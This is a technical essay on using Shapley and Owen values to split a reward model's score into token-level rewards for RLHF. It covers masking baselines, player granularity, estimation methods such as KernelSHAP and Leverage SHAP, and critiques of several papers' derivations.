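$$\sum_i \phi_i = r(x,y) - b(x,n).$$

If b, the score of the all-blank response, depended only on the prompt, subtracting it would not affect comparisons between responses, because each would lose the same amount. But if b depends on the number of tokens n, the total reward includes a term for length. Suppose b falls by 0.01 with each extra blank. Two responses of 100 and 200 tokens both score 3, but their blank versions score −1 and −2. Their shares then total 4 and 5, so the policy gets an extra point for the longer response even though the reward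 model scores both equally. If b rises with length, the policy loses reward for writing more.

The baseline, which is the score with every token masked, can vary with the length of the text. The demonstration in SHAP's *text plot* applies a BERT-type sentiment classifier to film reviews and scores each by the log-odds that it is favourable. With every token masked, four reviews score −2.17, −0.72, −2.18 and −2.17, or about a 10% chance of being favourable for three of them and 33% for the other. None of the masked texts contains any of the original words, so only the number of masks can explain the difference. The review that scores −0.72 has more than 500 tokens and fills the classifier's whole input window, while the others have roughly 150 to 200 and score almost the same despite their different lengths.

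If these scores were rewards, the long review's score of −4.13 would produce shares totalling −3.41. With the same baseline as the other reviews, the total would be −1.96. The extra loss of about 1.45 points is unrelated to the review's content.

Cao and colleagues compute their values with the SHAP package, which does not treat the empty text's score as zero by default. One version of SHAP's code for computing Owen values, *_partition.py*, scores the fully masked text anew for each input unless the masking tool specifies a fixed background. It then divides only the difference between the full score and that baseline, so the shares would add up to r(x, y) − b(x, n). Cao and colleagues don't mention correcting for this, so the shares their policy received may not add up to the total they state.

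Cao and colleagues' definition changes only the score of the empty coalition, a text without any words. This restores the total to r(x, y) but shifts every share. In the mushroom example with blanks, b is −1.5, so the share of "safe" falls from 0.75 to 0 and the other share falls from 2.75 to 2.

The shares also come to depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score for the prompt would add 2.5 to each word's share. shapiq, another package for computing Shapley values, avoids both problems by subtracting the empty text's score from every coalition's score, which doesn't change the shares. However, the total of the shares may then depend on the response's length.

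A developer could keep the better-behaved shares and add the missing b(x, n) separately at the last token, so that the total is r(x, y) again. Making the empty text the same for every response is even simpler. Deletion and replacing the whole response with a single mask both do this. The baseline then depends only on the prompt, and the total no longer has a length term.

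## Which pieces of text should count as players?

The shares depend on whether a developer cuts the response into tokens, phrases or sentences, even when the reward model and the way of filling gaps stay the same.

### Tokens, phrases and sentences

Cao and colleagues propose using tokens as players for very short responses, phrases for medium-length ones and sentences for long ones. In their experiments, the policy writes 16 to 24 tokens for a film review, 53 for a summary and up to 256 for an answer to an instruction.

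Tokens give the finest-grained credit, and they are the units the policy actually chooses. In the film review, only token-level shares can separate the 4.0 points that "moving" earned from the 0.5 earned by the "and" just before it. But a summary of 53 tokens has about nine quadrillion coalitions. Removing a token can also leave part of a word behind or break a whole sentence.

Cao and colleagues find phrases with a constituency parse, a tree that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. In "The old dog chased a ball", the tree first separates "The old dog" from "chased a ball", and then "chased" from "a ball". Tokens that share an ancestor in the tree can form one player. Using those three pieces as players gives eight coalitions, compared with 64 for the six separate words, and a higher proportion of the resulting fragments read like English. However, each phrase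 gets only one number, so if "Not safe" is a single player, its share can't show how much "Not" contributed.

Sentences are the easiest pieces to find and give the fewest coalitions, and removing one leaves the grammar of the others intact. But a sentence that states one fact correctly and another wrongly gets a single share for both. If the whole response is one sentence, that sentence is the only player and gets the entire score above the baseline.

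A developer also has to decide which part of the output to divide into players. In Nath and colleagues' search task, the policy writes its reasoning before the query. Only phrases in the query are players, which makes sense because the search system never receives the reasoning. In their task of summarising a customer's tastes, the players are sentences of the reasoning, which is the text the reward model scores.

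There is little evidence about which size works best. Cao and colleagues compared tokens with phrases on summarisation and found similar reward curves, although phrases took only about a seventh of the GPU time. They ran each version once because token-level training took too much compute to repeat. One run of each could easily miss a modest difference, but the results give no sign that the finer credit was worth the extra GPU time. They don't report a comparison between phrases and sentences.

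### Merging pieces changes the shares

A phrase's share can differ from the sum of its tokens' shares. In the "I like apples" example, the Shapley values of "I" and "like" add up to 0.933. When "I like" is a single player, it raises the score from 0 to 0.9 if it arrives first and from 1.2 to 2.1 if it arrives after "apples", so its share is 0.9. The other 0.033 goes to "apples", although no score in the table has changed.

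The difference comes from the joint effect of all three words, which is worth 0.2. With three players, "I" and "like" each get a third of it, or two thirds together. After the merger there are two players, so "I like" gets half. More generally, if k players produce a joint effect, any two of them together get 2/k of it when separate and 1/(k − 1) when merged. These fractions are equal when k is 2. When k is larger, merging the two reduces their share, so they get less credit if the effect is positive and less blame if it is negative.

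The change is tiny in this example, but it can be large. Suppose a response scores 1 if it contains both a definition and an example, and 0 otherwise. If sentences are the players and each part takes one sentence, each part gets half the credit. If the policy writes the same definition as two sentences, both necessary, each of the three sentences gets a third of the credit, so the definition gets two thirds. With tokens as players, a definition of 20 tokens would get 80% and an example of five would get 20%, if every token is necessary. Using smaller pieces as players therefore gives longer passages more of the credit wherever the parts of a response depend on one another.

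### The Owen value

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a rule for games whose players already belong to groups, such as members of a parliament who belong to parties. This rule, the Owen value, averages a player's marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

Put "I" and "like" in one group and "apples" in another. Two of the six orders have "apples" arriving between "I" and "like", so four remain. Taking the marginal contributions for those four orders from the earlier table gives

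$$\text{I: } \frac{0.3+0.4+0.1+0.4}{4} = 0.3, \qquad \text{like: } \frac{0.6+0.5+0.8+0.5}{4} = 0.6, \qquad \text{apples: } \frac{4 \times 1.2}{4} = 1.2.$$

The shares still add up to 2.1, because each order still runs from the empty text to the full one. "I" and "like" together get 0.9, the same as "I like" got as a single player. These totals always match because the Owen value, in effect, treats the groups as players and divides the score among them, then divides each group's total among its members. A developer can therefore have token shares that agree with the phrase shares.

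The Owen value satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player property, but its symmetry condition has two parts. Interchangeable members of the same group get equal shares, and interchangeable groups get equal totals, even if their sizes differ. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) replaces the condition on groups with a weaker one, which applies only if every member of one group is mutually dependent with every member of the other.

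Grouping sentences by paragraph can easily change how much credit each one gets. Suppose four sentences score 1 together and any smaller combination scores 0. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the first three form one paragraph and the last stands alone, each paragraph gets 1/2. The Owen values are then 1/6 for each of the first three sentences and 1/2 for the last, which gets three times as much as any other because of the paragraph break.

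Koo and colleagues use Owen values to save computation, and write in their appendix that these "provably produce the same solution" as Shapley values. The example in that same appendix refutes this, since the Owen values are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 and the Shapley values are 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. For the claim, they cite López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, who prove something different. A player's Shapley value is the average of its Owen values over all groupings of the same kind, meaning those with the same number of groups of the same sizes. Three words can form a pair and a single in three ways:

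| Groups | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| {I, like} and {apples} | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.200 |
| {I, apples} and {like} | 0.300 | 0.650 | 1.150 |
| {like, apples} and {I} | 0.350 | 0.600 | 1.150 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |

*The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) shows that the expected Owen value equals the Shapley value when the grouping is drawn at random in a way that favours no player. But a training run uses only one grouping for each response and doesn't average over the others.

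The two values agree if no joint effect involves more than two pieces, because both rules split a pair's joint effect equally. Koo and colleagues' mistake therefore matters most where three or more pieces of a response are useful only together, as in a chain of reasoning. It doesn't invalidate their training results, since Owen values are also a reasonable way to divide a score.

### Owen values over a whole tree

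A parse tree contains groups within groups. Cao and colleagues handle this by applying Owen's idea at every level, so the allowed orders keep together the members of each phrase and of each smaller phrase inside it.

Suppose every group in the tree splits into two parts. One can then generate an allowed order by tossing a coin at each split to decide which part goes first. Follow the path from piece i up to the top of the tree, and at each of the d splits along the way, note the branch on the other side. When piece i arrives, each of these branches is either completely present or completely absent, with equal probability. The value of i is therefore

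$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{Q} \big[\, v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q) \,\big],$$

where Q runs over the $2^d$ ways of including or excluding whole branches. For "I", the branches are "like" and "apples", which gives the same four marginal contributions as before.

This restriction saves a lot of scoring. With four pieces in two pairs, the calculation needs 12 of the 16 coalitions and skips the four that take one piece from each pair. With eight pieces in a balanced tree, it needs 44 of 256. SHAP's routine for Owen values works recursively down such a hierarchy, and its documentation gives the running time as quadratic in the number of inputs for a balanced tree. A lopsided tree, from which one piece splits off at a time, loses this advantage because the deepest piece has n − 1 branches beside its path, so its value again depends on every subset of the other pieces.

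The tree also affects the result when the number of evaluations is limited. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the documentation of an older version, the routine then often assigns credit to a whole branch without dividing it among the individual inputs. The documentation describes this as suitable for text, where a run of words makes sense as a unit. A developer who specifies tokens as players may therefore find credit assigned to whole phrases.

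Research on images suggests that the choice of tree matters. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds a tree from the contents of each image and reports better explanations, in fewer steps down the tree, than methods with a fixed hierarchy. A tree based on grammar might similarly help with text by keeping "not" with the word it negates. Cao and colleagues describe their tree only as the output of "a heuristic parsing algorithm" and don't compare it with alternatives.

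### The adjacent-segment rule

Nath and colleagues call their shares Owen values too, but they calculate something else. For each segment j, they take every run of consecutive segments that j would extend into a longer run, including the empty one. The share of j is the plain average of its marginal contributions to those runs. For three segments, with v(∅) = 0, the shares are

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1 &= \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(1) + v(12) - v(2) + v(123) - v(23)\big],\\
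\phi_2 &= \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(2) + v(12) - v(1) + v(23) - v(3)\big],\\
\phi_3 &= \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(3) + v(23) - v(2) + v(123) - v(12)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Most of the terms cancel in the sum, which leaves

$$\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3 = \frac{2v(123) + v(12) + v(23) - v(2)}{3}.$$

For "I like apples", the shares are 0.367, 0.533 and 1.2. They add up to 2.1, the score of the whole response, but only by coincidence. If "like" alone scored 0.2 instead of 0.5, the shares would add up to 2.2, even though the whole response would still score 2.1. Under an efficient rule, changing a fragment's score can move credit between the pieces but can't change the sum of their shares.

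The rule also isn't an Owen value under any grouping, because Owen's groups don't overlap, whereas here "like" belongs to both "I like" and "like apples". To support their statement that the restriction preserves the core fairness guarantees, Nath and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on Shapley values and Sobol' indices by Art Owen, who is not the Owen that the Owen value is named after.

They also limit the width of the runs, usually to eight segments, and add the complete response as a special case. With a limit of eight, the score of a complete ten-phrase query doesn't affect how the rule divides the credit, because every marginal contribution compares two texts that differ by one phrase, and there is no run of nine phrases to compare with the complete query. That score still affects training because it determines the advantage. A typical query has about eight phrases, so the limit usually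 makes no difference.

Nath and colleagues' illustration weakens their case against scattered fragments. It has three phrases, "blue midi dress", "summer wedding" and "elegant style", and the rule excludes "blue midi dress elegant style", which is a good search query. They acknowledge that their method may underrepresent dependencies between distant segments. In an essay, these could include the link between a definition in the first paragraph and its use in the last.

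Jianbo Chen and colleagues proposed two other locality rules for text in 2019. L-Shapley calculates each word's Shapley value in a small game that contains only that word and its near neighbours. With two neighbours on each side, the game has 32 coalitions, however long the text is. C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words that include the word being scored. It compares each run with the same run minus that word, and gives longer runs less weight. It can therefore compare "I like apples" with "I … apples", a comparison that Nath and colleagues' rule cannot make. Chen and colleagues presented both methods as approximations to the Shapley value and proved bounds on the error when distant words interact only weakly.

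### Does adjacency help in training?

Nath and colleagues tested their rule by varying the maximum width, mainly on ESCI, a set of real Amazon shopping queries. They measured the results with NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant products appear nearer the top. The table also includes a second task, in which the policy writes queries for the fashion retailer H&M. Each NDCG figure is an average over training.

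| Maximum width | NDCG on ESCI | NDCG on H&M | Coalitions scored per H&M query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.691 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.688 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.690 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 0.706 | 0.689 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 0.753 | 0.687 | 28.9 |
| 8 | 0.782 | 0.687 | 39.2 |
| 12 | 0.595 | 0.686 | 40.4 |
| 16 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 40.5 |

Nath and colleagues conclude that a moderate width is best. They cite the score of 0.782 at width 8 and blame diluted credit for the drop to 0.595 at width 12. But at width 16, where the dilution should be worse, the score is 0.764. Most queries have only six to ten phrases, so limits of 12 and 16 allow almost the same coalitions, as the last column shows for H&M. If ESCI queries are of similar length, the gap of 0.17 between those two settings is probably noise. In that case, the lead of width 8 over width 2, which is less than 0.03, is very weak evidence that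 width 8 is better.

The H&M results don't support a best width of 8 either, because their averages are almost identical at every width. In a further test with 100 held-out H&M queries, width 4 had the best final score, although that width came second to last on ESCI. Narrow runs may be risky, though, because in the same test NDCG at width 2 reached 0.75 by step 200 and then fell to 0.44 by step 1,000.

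Dropping the adjacency rule had a far larger effect. When Nath and colleagues allowed any combination of up to eight phrases, NDCG on ESCI was only 0.113, and it ranged from 0.041 to 0.163 in three similar runs. However, these runs evaluated only 8 or 16 coalitions per response, while the run that reached 0.782 could evaluate up to 96. A query of eight phrases has 256 coalitions. Among 16 chosen at random, only about four pairs differ by exactly one phrase, so at least half the phrases would typically have no marginal contribution to average. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to spreading a fixed budget over many more combinations.

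Their table also doesn't give the number of responses per prompt for these runs. That number matters because cutting it from eight to two lowered the score at width 8 from 0.782 to 0.250, even with adjacency in place.

The collapse is good evidence against estimating credit from a handful of random subsets, but little evidence that non-adjacent combinations are harmful in themselves. A fairer test would compare training on exact Shapley values with training on the adjacent-segment shares. This would take little compute, because a query of six phrases has only 64 coalitions and a budget of 96 is enough to evaluate them all.

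## How are the values estimated without scoring every subset?

Scoring every coalition is feasible for a response of ten sentences, but a response of 30 phrases has more than a billion coalitions. Owen values require fewer coalitions because they use a different rule to split the score. The methods below instead estimate the Shapley values themselves from the scores of a small sample of coalitions.

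### Sampling random orders

The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value. It starts from the empty text, adds the pieces one at a time in a random order, and scores the text after each addition. A piece's estimated value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over repeated runs with new random orders. With n pieces, each order takes n − 1 new scores, because the empty text and the full response need scoring only once.

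The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The Shapley value is the average change over all n! orders, and each order is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected result of a single draw is the Shapley value.

If a single draw has a standard deviation of σ, the average of m independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√m. In the "I like apples" example, "I" adds between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.107. Averaging over four orders halves that to 0.053, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.011. Each further decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many orders.

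The estimated shares add up to the correct total even when only a few orders are sampled, because the changes in each order add up to that total. The errors in the shares therefore sum to zero, so if one piece gets too much credit, others get too little.

Running each order backwards as well makes the estimate more precise. The estimate for "I" has a standard deviation of 0.075 with two independent orders and 0.047 with an order and its reverse. When two pieces have a joint effect, whichever is added second gets all of it. Reversing the order gives the effect to the other piece, so averaging the two runs splits it equally, as the Shapley value requires. If no joint effect involves more than two pieces, a single order and its reverse give the exact answer. In the example, all the remaining error comes from the joint effect of 0.2 among the three words.

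### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each score for only two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, the regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses every score for every player. It approximates v by a linear surrogate, a formula that gives each piece a fixed worth regardless of its company:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

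The method chooses the numbers φ to minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \mu(|S|)\,\big[v(S) - g(S)\big]^2, \qquad \mu(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

where μ(s) is the weight, or kernel, for coalitions of size s. For the empty text and the full response the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The surrogate must therefore match those two scores exactly. This fixes φ₀ at v(∅) and makes the shares sum to Δ = v(N) − v(∅).

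With these weights, the best-fitting φ are exactly the Shapley values, while other weights generally give different values. LIME, the second method Koo and colleagues tried, also fits a linear formula to altered texts but weights them with a different kernel.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution. Represent each coalition as a column z of ones and zeros, with a one for each piece it keeps, and draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel. Let A be the average of $zz^\top$ and b the average of z(v(z) − v(∅)). Then

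$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - \Delta}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right),$$

where **1** is a column of ones. If the averages cover every coalition, this simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{n} + \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\tfrac12 - a}.$$

Here a is the probability that a coalition contains two particular players, and $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$. Each piece gets an equal share of the total, adjusted up or down according to how well the coalitions that contain it score.

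For three words, the kernel is 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 for single words and 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3 for pairs, so all six coalitions count equally. The three coalitions that contain "I" score 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3, which makes its b equal to 2.5/6 = 0.417. The other two words have 3.1/6 = 0.517 and 4.2/6 = 0.7, and the average of the three is 0.544. Only one coalition in six contains any particular pair, so a = 1/6 and the divisor is 1/3. The shares are therefore

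$$0.7 + 3(0.417 - 0.544) = 0.317, \qquad 0.7 + 3(0.517-0.544) = 0.617, \qquad 0.7 + 3(0.7-0.544) = 1.167,$$

with small rounding differences. These are the Shapley values. The surrogate itself fits less well:

| Pieces kept | Score v(S) | Surrogate g(S) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.3 | 0.317 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.617 |
| apples | 1.2 | 1.167 |
| I, like | 0.9 | 0.933 |
| I, apples | 1.3 | 1.483 |
| like, apples | 1.7 | 1.783 |

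No linear formula could match all these scores, because the words affect one another.

Koo and colleagues' appendix gives a different kernel, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which belongs in the subset formula for the Shapley value. In the regression, it would give pairs twice the weight of single words, and the weight for the full response would require the factorial of −1. Even with the total fixed at 2.1, the fit would return 0.311, 0.644 and 1.144. The paper's worked values are unaffected because they come from the subset formula.

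With more players, the correct kernel gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten sentences, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, scores them, and solves the same regression on the sample alone. The constraint still makes the shares add up exactly.

### A little bias for much less noise

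KernelSHAP estimates both A and b from samples, and the interaction between the two estimates makes it hard to prove that the method is unbiased. Because A doesn't depend on any scores, Covert and Lee were able to build an unbiased version that calculates A exactly and estimates only b. In 250 runs on one prediction from a model of census incomes, the original had virtually no bias and far less variance than the unbiased version. Across four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

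The unbiased version does worse even though it uses the exact A. An additive game, where each piece adds a fixed amount to the score, shows why. The original's regression recovers the values exactly once it has enough different coalitions to separate the pieces' effects. The unbiased version still has random error in b, because its sample contains some pieces more often than others and the exact A doesn't correct for that.

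Covert and Lee also suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the estimated shares is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest shares. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, in theory for the unbiased version and in their experiments for the original. Relaxing the threshold from 1% to 10% therefore cuts the required samples a hundredfold, which matters a great deal when every response needs new shares.

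Covert and Lee also show that the estimates still converge to the right values with only one random outcome per sampled coalition, because the regression averages over coalitions and outcomes together. Resampling, in which the policy fills the gaps with its own words, therefore needs only one completion per sampled coalition. In their tests on two related explanation methods, estimators that computed the full average for each coalition were too slow to run to convergence.

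### Why complements help

Covert and Lee got their largest practical gain by scoring each sampled coalition together with its complement, the text made of the pieces the coalition leaves out. Sampling an order together with its reverse also produces these pairs, because the coalitions in one are the complements of those in the other. Pairing made the original KernelSHAP nine times faster on average, ranging from 2.5 to 14 times across the four datasets.

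They also write that, for the unbiased version, pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate in every game. Their proof shows only that pairing lowers the variance of each $b_i$, but the shares depend on the differences $b_i - \bar b$, which can become noisier. If a complement's score is always the negative of the coalition's, the second score adds no information and pairing wastes half the budget. *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition for when pairing helps estimators of this kind, and finds that pairing can increase the error when the product of the two scores, suitably averaged, isn't positive.

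*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling benefits KernelSHAP, the ordinary regression. It also shows that the errors approach a normal distribution, so the shares can have error bars. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why pairing helps. Adding a term for every pair of players to the linear surrogate should make it describe v better. *PolySHAP* proves that when the samples come in complementary pairs, this extended fit and the plain linear fit return identical Shapley estimates. Pairing therefore gives KernelSHAP the accuracy of a model with pairwise effects without having to fit one.

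Adding terms for groups of three improves the estimates, provided there are enough samples. But a 53-token summary would need 24,857 coefficients for its single tokens, pairs and triples, and at least as many scores to determine them. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the time to solve the regression also grows with the square of the number of terms. For text, adding groups of three is practical only with few players.

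### Choosing coalitions better

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a sensible heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces them with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data can influence a regression. Computing these scores normally requires listing every row, and here there is one row for each of nearly 2ⁿ coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. It also scores the complement of each coalition it draws and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

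This small change guarantees that, with high probability, the surrogate's squared error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible when the number of scores is proportional to n log n + n/ε. The accuracy of the shares also depends on how nearly additive the game is. The bound on their squared error is proportional to γ, which compares what the best linear formula fails to explain with what it explains. On four small datasets, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40. A response whose steps are useful only together would tend to have a higher γ, and so need more scores for the same accuracy.

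No sampling method can guarantee that every estimated share is within a fixed factor of its true value. Musco and Witter give the example of a game whose value is zero for every coalition except possibly one. If that exception exists, its members have nonzero shares, but finding it could require checking all 2ⁿ coalitions.

In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the SHAP package's optimised KernelSHAP. On the four datasets with the most features, whose feature counts are closer to the number of tokens in a response, its error was between 49% and 75% of KernelSHAP's. The table gives results for one of these, Communities, with ten scored coalitions per feature. Relative squared error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values.

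| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.118 | 34% |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.026 | 16% |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP package | 0.023 | 15% |
| Permutation sampling, SHAP package | 0.029 | 17% |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.067 | 26% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 | 12% |

Pairing matters more here than the sampling probabilities. Permutation sampling is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a simple and unbiased method, since it is only slightly worse than the package's KernelSHAP here and was slightly better on another large dataset.

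The best probabilities for choosing each subset size also depend on the estimator. *Adalina* finds that, for its own framework, the best probability of choosing size s is proportional to the square root of 1/(s(n − s)), where n is the number of tokens or spans. This distribution lies between KernelSHAP's, which is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and Leverage SHAP's, which gives every size the same probability.

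### Correcting an approximation

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use the additivity axiom to combine regression with sampling. For any function f on the coalitions,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f).$$

Witter and colleagues fit a function f that approximates v and whose Shapley values are quick to compute, then use sampling only for the difference v − f. For each player, the sampling step compares the scores of coalitions that contain the player with the scores of those that don't, so every score is used in every player's estimate. Applied directly to v, this would be very noisy, because the error depends on the size of the scores, not just the differences between them. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the Shapley values unchanged but makes the estimate worse. If f is accurate, v − f is small and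 so is the noise. To keep the estimate unbiased, they fit f on one part of the sample and correct it on another.

With decision trees as f and 40 scores per player, the average squared error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP. The root-mean-square error was about 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8 times lower, respectively.

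These results probably overstate the benefit for reward models. On datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues needed a model whose true Shapley values they could compute, so they used a random forest. A forest is made of decision trees, so it is unusually easy for a tree-based f to imitate, whereas a reward model is a neural network. The results also rely on a large budget of forty scores per player, which would mean 2,120 reward model evaluations for one 53-token summary. With few samples, the tree-based method does worse than KernelSHAP. For budgets of up to five scores per player, Witter and colleagues point to another tree-based method, Proxy SPEX, which beats KernelSHAP but is biased.

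### Training a network to predict the shares

All these methods start from scratch for each response. Amortised estimation instead trains a network on many responses to predict all the shares for a new one in a single pass. Musco and Witter treat this as a separate problem from their own because it requires many related games, but reinforcement learning provides them, since each response is a new game scored by the same reward model.

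FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains such a network with KernelSHAP's own objective. For each training example, it samples coalitions and adjusts the network so that the sum of the predicted shares in each coalition moves closer to v(S). Training doesn't require the true Shapley values. A final step can spread any shortfall equally among the players to make the total exact. For text classifiers, Chenghao Yang and colleagues instead used many model evaluations in 2023 to compute accurate Shapley values for a set of texts, then trained a network to reproduce them.

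The policy changes during RLHF, so a network that learned from its early responses may be accurate on those and wrong on later responses that are longer or worded differently. The network's errors would also be systematic. Sampling might give a stock phrase too much credit in one response and too little in the next, but a network could overcredit the phrase every time, and training would then reinforce its use.

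Continued training on recent responses would reduce this problem, and FastSHAP's objective suits such training because it can use as little as one new coalition score per response. A developer could also regularly compare the predictions with careful KernelSHAP estimates for a few responses. Witter and colleagues' correction is another safeguard. If f is the sum of the predicted shares, then $\phi_i(f)$ is the prediction for piece i, and a few extra scores give an unbiased correction. With only a few scores, the noise this correction adds may outweigh the bias it removes.

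### When the estimate is the reward

An explanation with small errors is still useful to a reader, but a training algorithm acts on every value it receives. For example, a filler word whose true share is zero will usually get a small reward or penalty from sampling error, and the algorithm will then raise or lower the word's probability.

Because permutation sampling and KernelSHAP keep the total exact, their errors only move reward between parts of the response. Suppose the only sampled order for "I like apples" is "apples", "I", "like". The estimated shares are then 0.1, 0.8 and 1.2 in the order of the text. The return-to-go is correct at "I" (2.1), but it is 2.0 instead of 1.783 at "like" and 1.2 instead of 1.167 at "apples". The error in the return-to-go at each token is the negative of the summed errors in the shares before it, so the return-to-go at the first token is always exact.

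The shares can add up exactly to the score even when the credit goes to the wrong pieces. Cao and colleagues argue that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but their proof uses only the fact that the shares add up to the score, so it would apply equally to random numbers with the same sum.

Unbiased noise does limited harm if the shares go straight into the reward. Errors in different responses are independent, so they tend to cancel over many updates, although they make each update less reliable and can slow learning. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for training even when it is too rough to explain a single response. Consistent errors, such as those caused by an outdated network or by the effect of gaps in the text on the reward model's score, don't cancel even over many responses.

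Noise can also turn into bias if a method transforms the shares before using them, as Koo and colleagues do with a softmax. Suppose two pieces have true shares of 2 and 0, and sampling is equally likely to return 3 and −1 or 1 and 1, so the estimates are right on average. The softmax would give the first piece 88% of the credit if it used the true shares. With the estimates, it gives that piece 98% half the time and 50% the other half, an average of 74%. Sampling more coalitions per response fixes this, but using more responses does not.

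Koo and colleagues' outer search can reduce the overall influence of noisy scores, but it applies the same weight to every token, so it can't identify which scores are wrong.

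## How do the values become a training signal, and does the goal stay the same?

Each estimated Shapley value belongs to a piece of text, but PPO and GRPO update a policy through rewards and advantages at individual tokens. Cao et al. and Koo et al. turn the values into rewards, which PPO's critic helps convert into advantages. Nath et al. train without a critic, so they use the values to rescale GRPO's advantages. All three groups say their method leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true only in a narrow sense for the first two methods, and Nath et al.'s argument doesn't establish it for theirs.

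### Paying each piece its share

SCAR pays each piece's share at the piece's last token. If piece i ends at token $t_i$, the payment at token t is

$$R^{\text{shap}}_t = \begin{cases} \phi_i & \text{if } t = t_i \text{ for some piece } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The full reward mixes these payments with the ordinary final score:

$$R_t(\alpha) = R^{\text{KL}}_t + \alpha\, R^{\text{shap}}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y),$$

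where $R^{\text{KL}}_t$ is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Setting α to 0 gives the sparse reward, and setting it to 1 replaces the final score with the shares. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 for film reviews and for following instructions, and 1.0 for summaries. They don't report how their results vary with α.

The earlier response scores 2, with shares of 3 for its helpful sentence and −1 for the rude one that follows. With α at 0.8, the policy receives 2.4 at the end of the helpful sentence. At the end of the rude one, it receives −0.8 from the share and 0.4 from the final score, for a total of −0.4. The other tokens receive only the KL penalty, but the return-to-go at each of them includes the reward at the end of its sentence.

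### A softmax and a search for the weights

Koo and colleagues combine their softmax-weighted token rewards with a weighted copy of the original reward. Without the KL penalty, their reward is

$$r'_t = w_1\, \frac{e^{\phi_t}}{\sum_k e^{\phi_k}}\; r(x,y) + w_2\, \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The weight $w_1$ does the same job as SCAR's α. Some of their versions add terms based on LIME scores or the reward model's attention weights.

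The softmax removes negative credit. If the two sentences above were single tokens, their softmax weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. With $w_1 = 1$, their rewards would be 1.96 and 0.04 instead of 3 and −1. Some of the signal remains, because the rude token still gets a smaller reward than the helpful one, and its advantage can be negative if the critic predicted a higher value.

The problem is worse when a response has a negative score. Suppose the helpful token has a share of 1 and the rude one −3, so the response scores −2. The softmax weights are again 0.98 and 0.02, so the helpful token gets −1.96 and the rude one −0.04, which penalizes the helpful token far more than the rude one. Koo and colleagues' trained policies averaged between 4.3 and 6.6 on their test prompts, so negative scores were probably uncommon. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and another model could give most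 responses negative scores.

The softmax also flattens the credit in long responses. Suppose a response of 200 tokens scores 6, one token has a share of 0.5 and the others divide the remaining 5.5 equally. The important token's share is 18 times that of any other token, but after the softmax its reward is only 1.6 times that of any other token.

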